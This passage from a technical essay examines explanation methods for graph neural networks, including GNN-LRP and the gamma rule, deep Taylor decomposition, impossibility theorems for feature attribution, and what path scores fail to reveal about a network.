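AMP-ave, the fast search for important walks, relies on this similarity. Xiong and colleagues found the search accurate when γ was large enough, but not under LRP-0. The similarity may be a mild form of the effect that Sixt and colleagues describe, but this is an inference from the two sets of results and appears in neither paper.

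If all the neurons of a node divided their relevance in the same way, only the node's total would affect the rest of the walk. A node classifier would then divide its score among walks in the same proportions for every class, because every class starts from the same node. In real networks, the neurons still differ enough for the class to influence how much relevance each neighbour gets. Some of the similarity in the molecular data also comes from the way the atoms' features are coded, not from γ. Comparing GNN-LRP's top walks for different classes as γ increases could test the inference.

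### The theory behind the gamma rule

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Schnake and colleagues use to justify GNN-LRP, does not determine which rule is right. For the earlier neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ at the point (3, 2), any point where x₁ = x₂ can serve as the reference point. Choosing (3, 3) gives x₁ a share of 0 and x₂ a share of 1, which assigns the whole output to the input that lowers the sum.

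In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove a more general version of this problem. If the reference points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the reference points move with the input, as they do for the gamma rule, the theory can justify any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf also found that many reference points in a small network lay outside the region where the network behaves linearly, although the Taylor expansion requires them to be inside it.

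Arras and colleagues (2022) argued that deep Taylor explanations do not have the convergence problem. Sixt and Landgraf repeated that study and concluded that it showed how hard it is to evaluate explanations by experiment.

With γ = 0 and no biases, GNN-LRP's scores are exact terms of a Taylor expansion, so this criticism does not apply to them. With a larger γ, the theory motivates the gamma rule but does not prove that its scores are correct. The case for the rule then depends on its results in tests such as node flipping.

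### Impossibility theorems

A user often wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular scores cannot answer this question in general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for some baseline inputs.
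- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Suppose a model has one feature and outputs 0 at the baseline value of 0 and 2 at the actual value of 1. Any complete method must give the feature a score of 2, whether the output rises steadily from 0 to 2 or climbs to 3 halfway and then falls back to 2. But increasing the feature slightly above 1 would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second.

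Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near the actual input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with that score and that behaviour. In the worst case, someone who uses the scores alone to detect a behaviour will therefore have a false alarm rate at least as high as their correct detection rate, which is no better than guessing. In experiments on eight datasets, using SHAP and integrated gradients to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it, was close to guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

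The theorem does not directly apply to LRP. A ReLU network without biases cannot behave like the second model, because the network's output is proportional to the feature between 0 and 1. With biases, LRP-0 no longer conserves the output. LRP-0 also has an advantage over complete methods in general when changes are very small. If a feature is positive, its LRP-0 score has the same sign as the gradient, so it correctly indicates whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. The gamma rule has no such guarantee, and it can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

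The theorem also doesn't cover edges, because it assumes features that can take many values, and an edge is usually either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues' practical advice still applies, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on changed inputs. For example, one can test what a single edge does by deleting it and running the network again.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, two equally accurate models may each rely on a different one of two nearly identical features. A faithful ranking then changes from one model to the other, so it is unstable, and a ranking that avoids this by leaving the two features tied is incomplete. The paper's main examples are decision trees and linear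 models, but the core argument applies to any type of model where such disagreements occur. The result limits what a ranking can reveal about the data, though a ranking can still be faithful to one particular network.

### What a path score leaves out

A walk from a nitrogen atom to a carbon atom shows where information travelled, but not what the information was. The carbon's features might encode "next to a nitrogen", "next to anything other than carbon" or a pattern with no chemical name. A neuron-level walk identifies the neurons involved, but not what they represent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that their search could help by building on work by Achtibat and colleagues that traces relevance through individual concepts. Someone would still have to examine many graphs that activate a neuron to find out what it responds to.

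Path scores are also easy to mistake for predictions of how the output would change if a path were broken. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this among the common failures of attribution, where users expect a causal answer from a method that does not provide one. If a path scores 4, breaking it may not lower the output by 4, because the change may also switch a ReLU on or off.

Finally, an explanation of one prediction does not show how the network behaves on other inputs. In the three-node example, a second network without node 3's first-layer copy gives the same output and walk scores, so the explanation cannot distinguish the two networks. But if node 3's feature rises from 1 to 3, the original network outputs 8 and the second outputs 7.

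Averaging scores over many graphs helps find recurring patterns, but it can hide when those patterns apply. For example, it can hide that a positive word counts differently after "didn't". XGNN and GNNInterpreter, two methods Xiong and colleagues mention for explaining a whole model, generate a typical graph for each class, but that graph is still only an example. Testing whether a network follows a particular rule requires using the rule to predict the network's output on new graphs, including some where a simpler rule would predict a different output.
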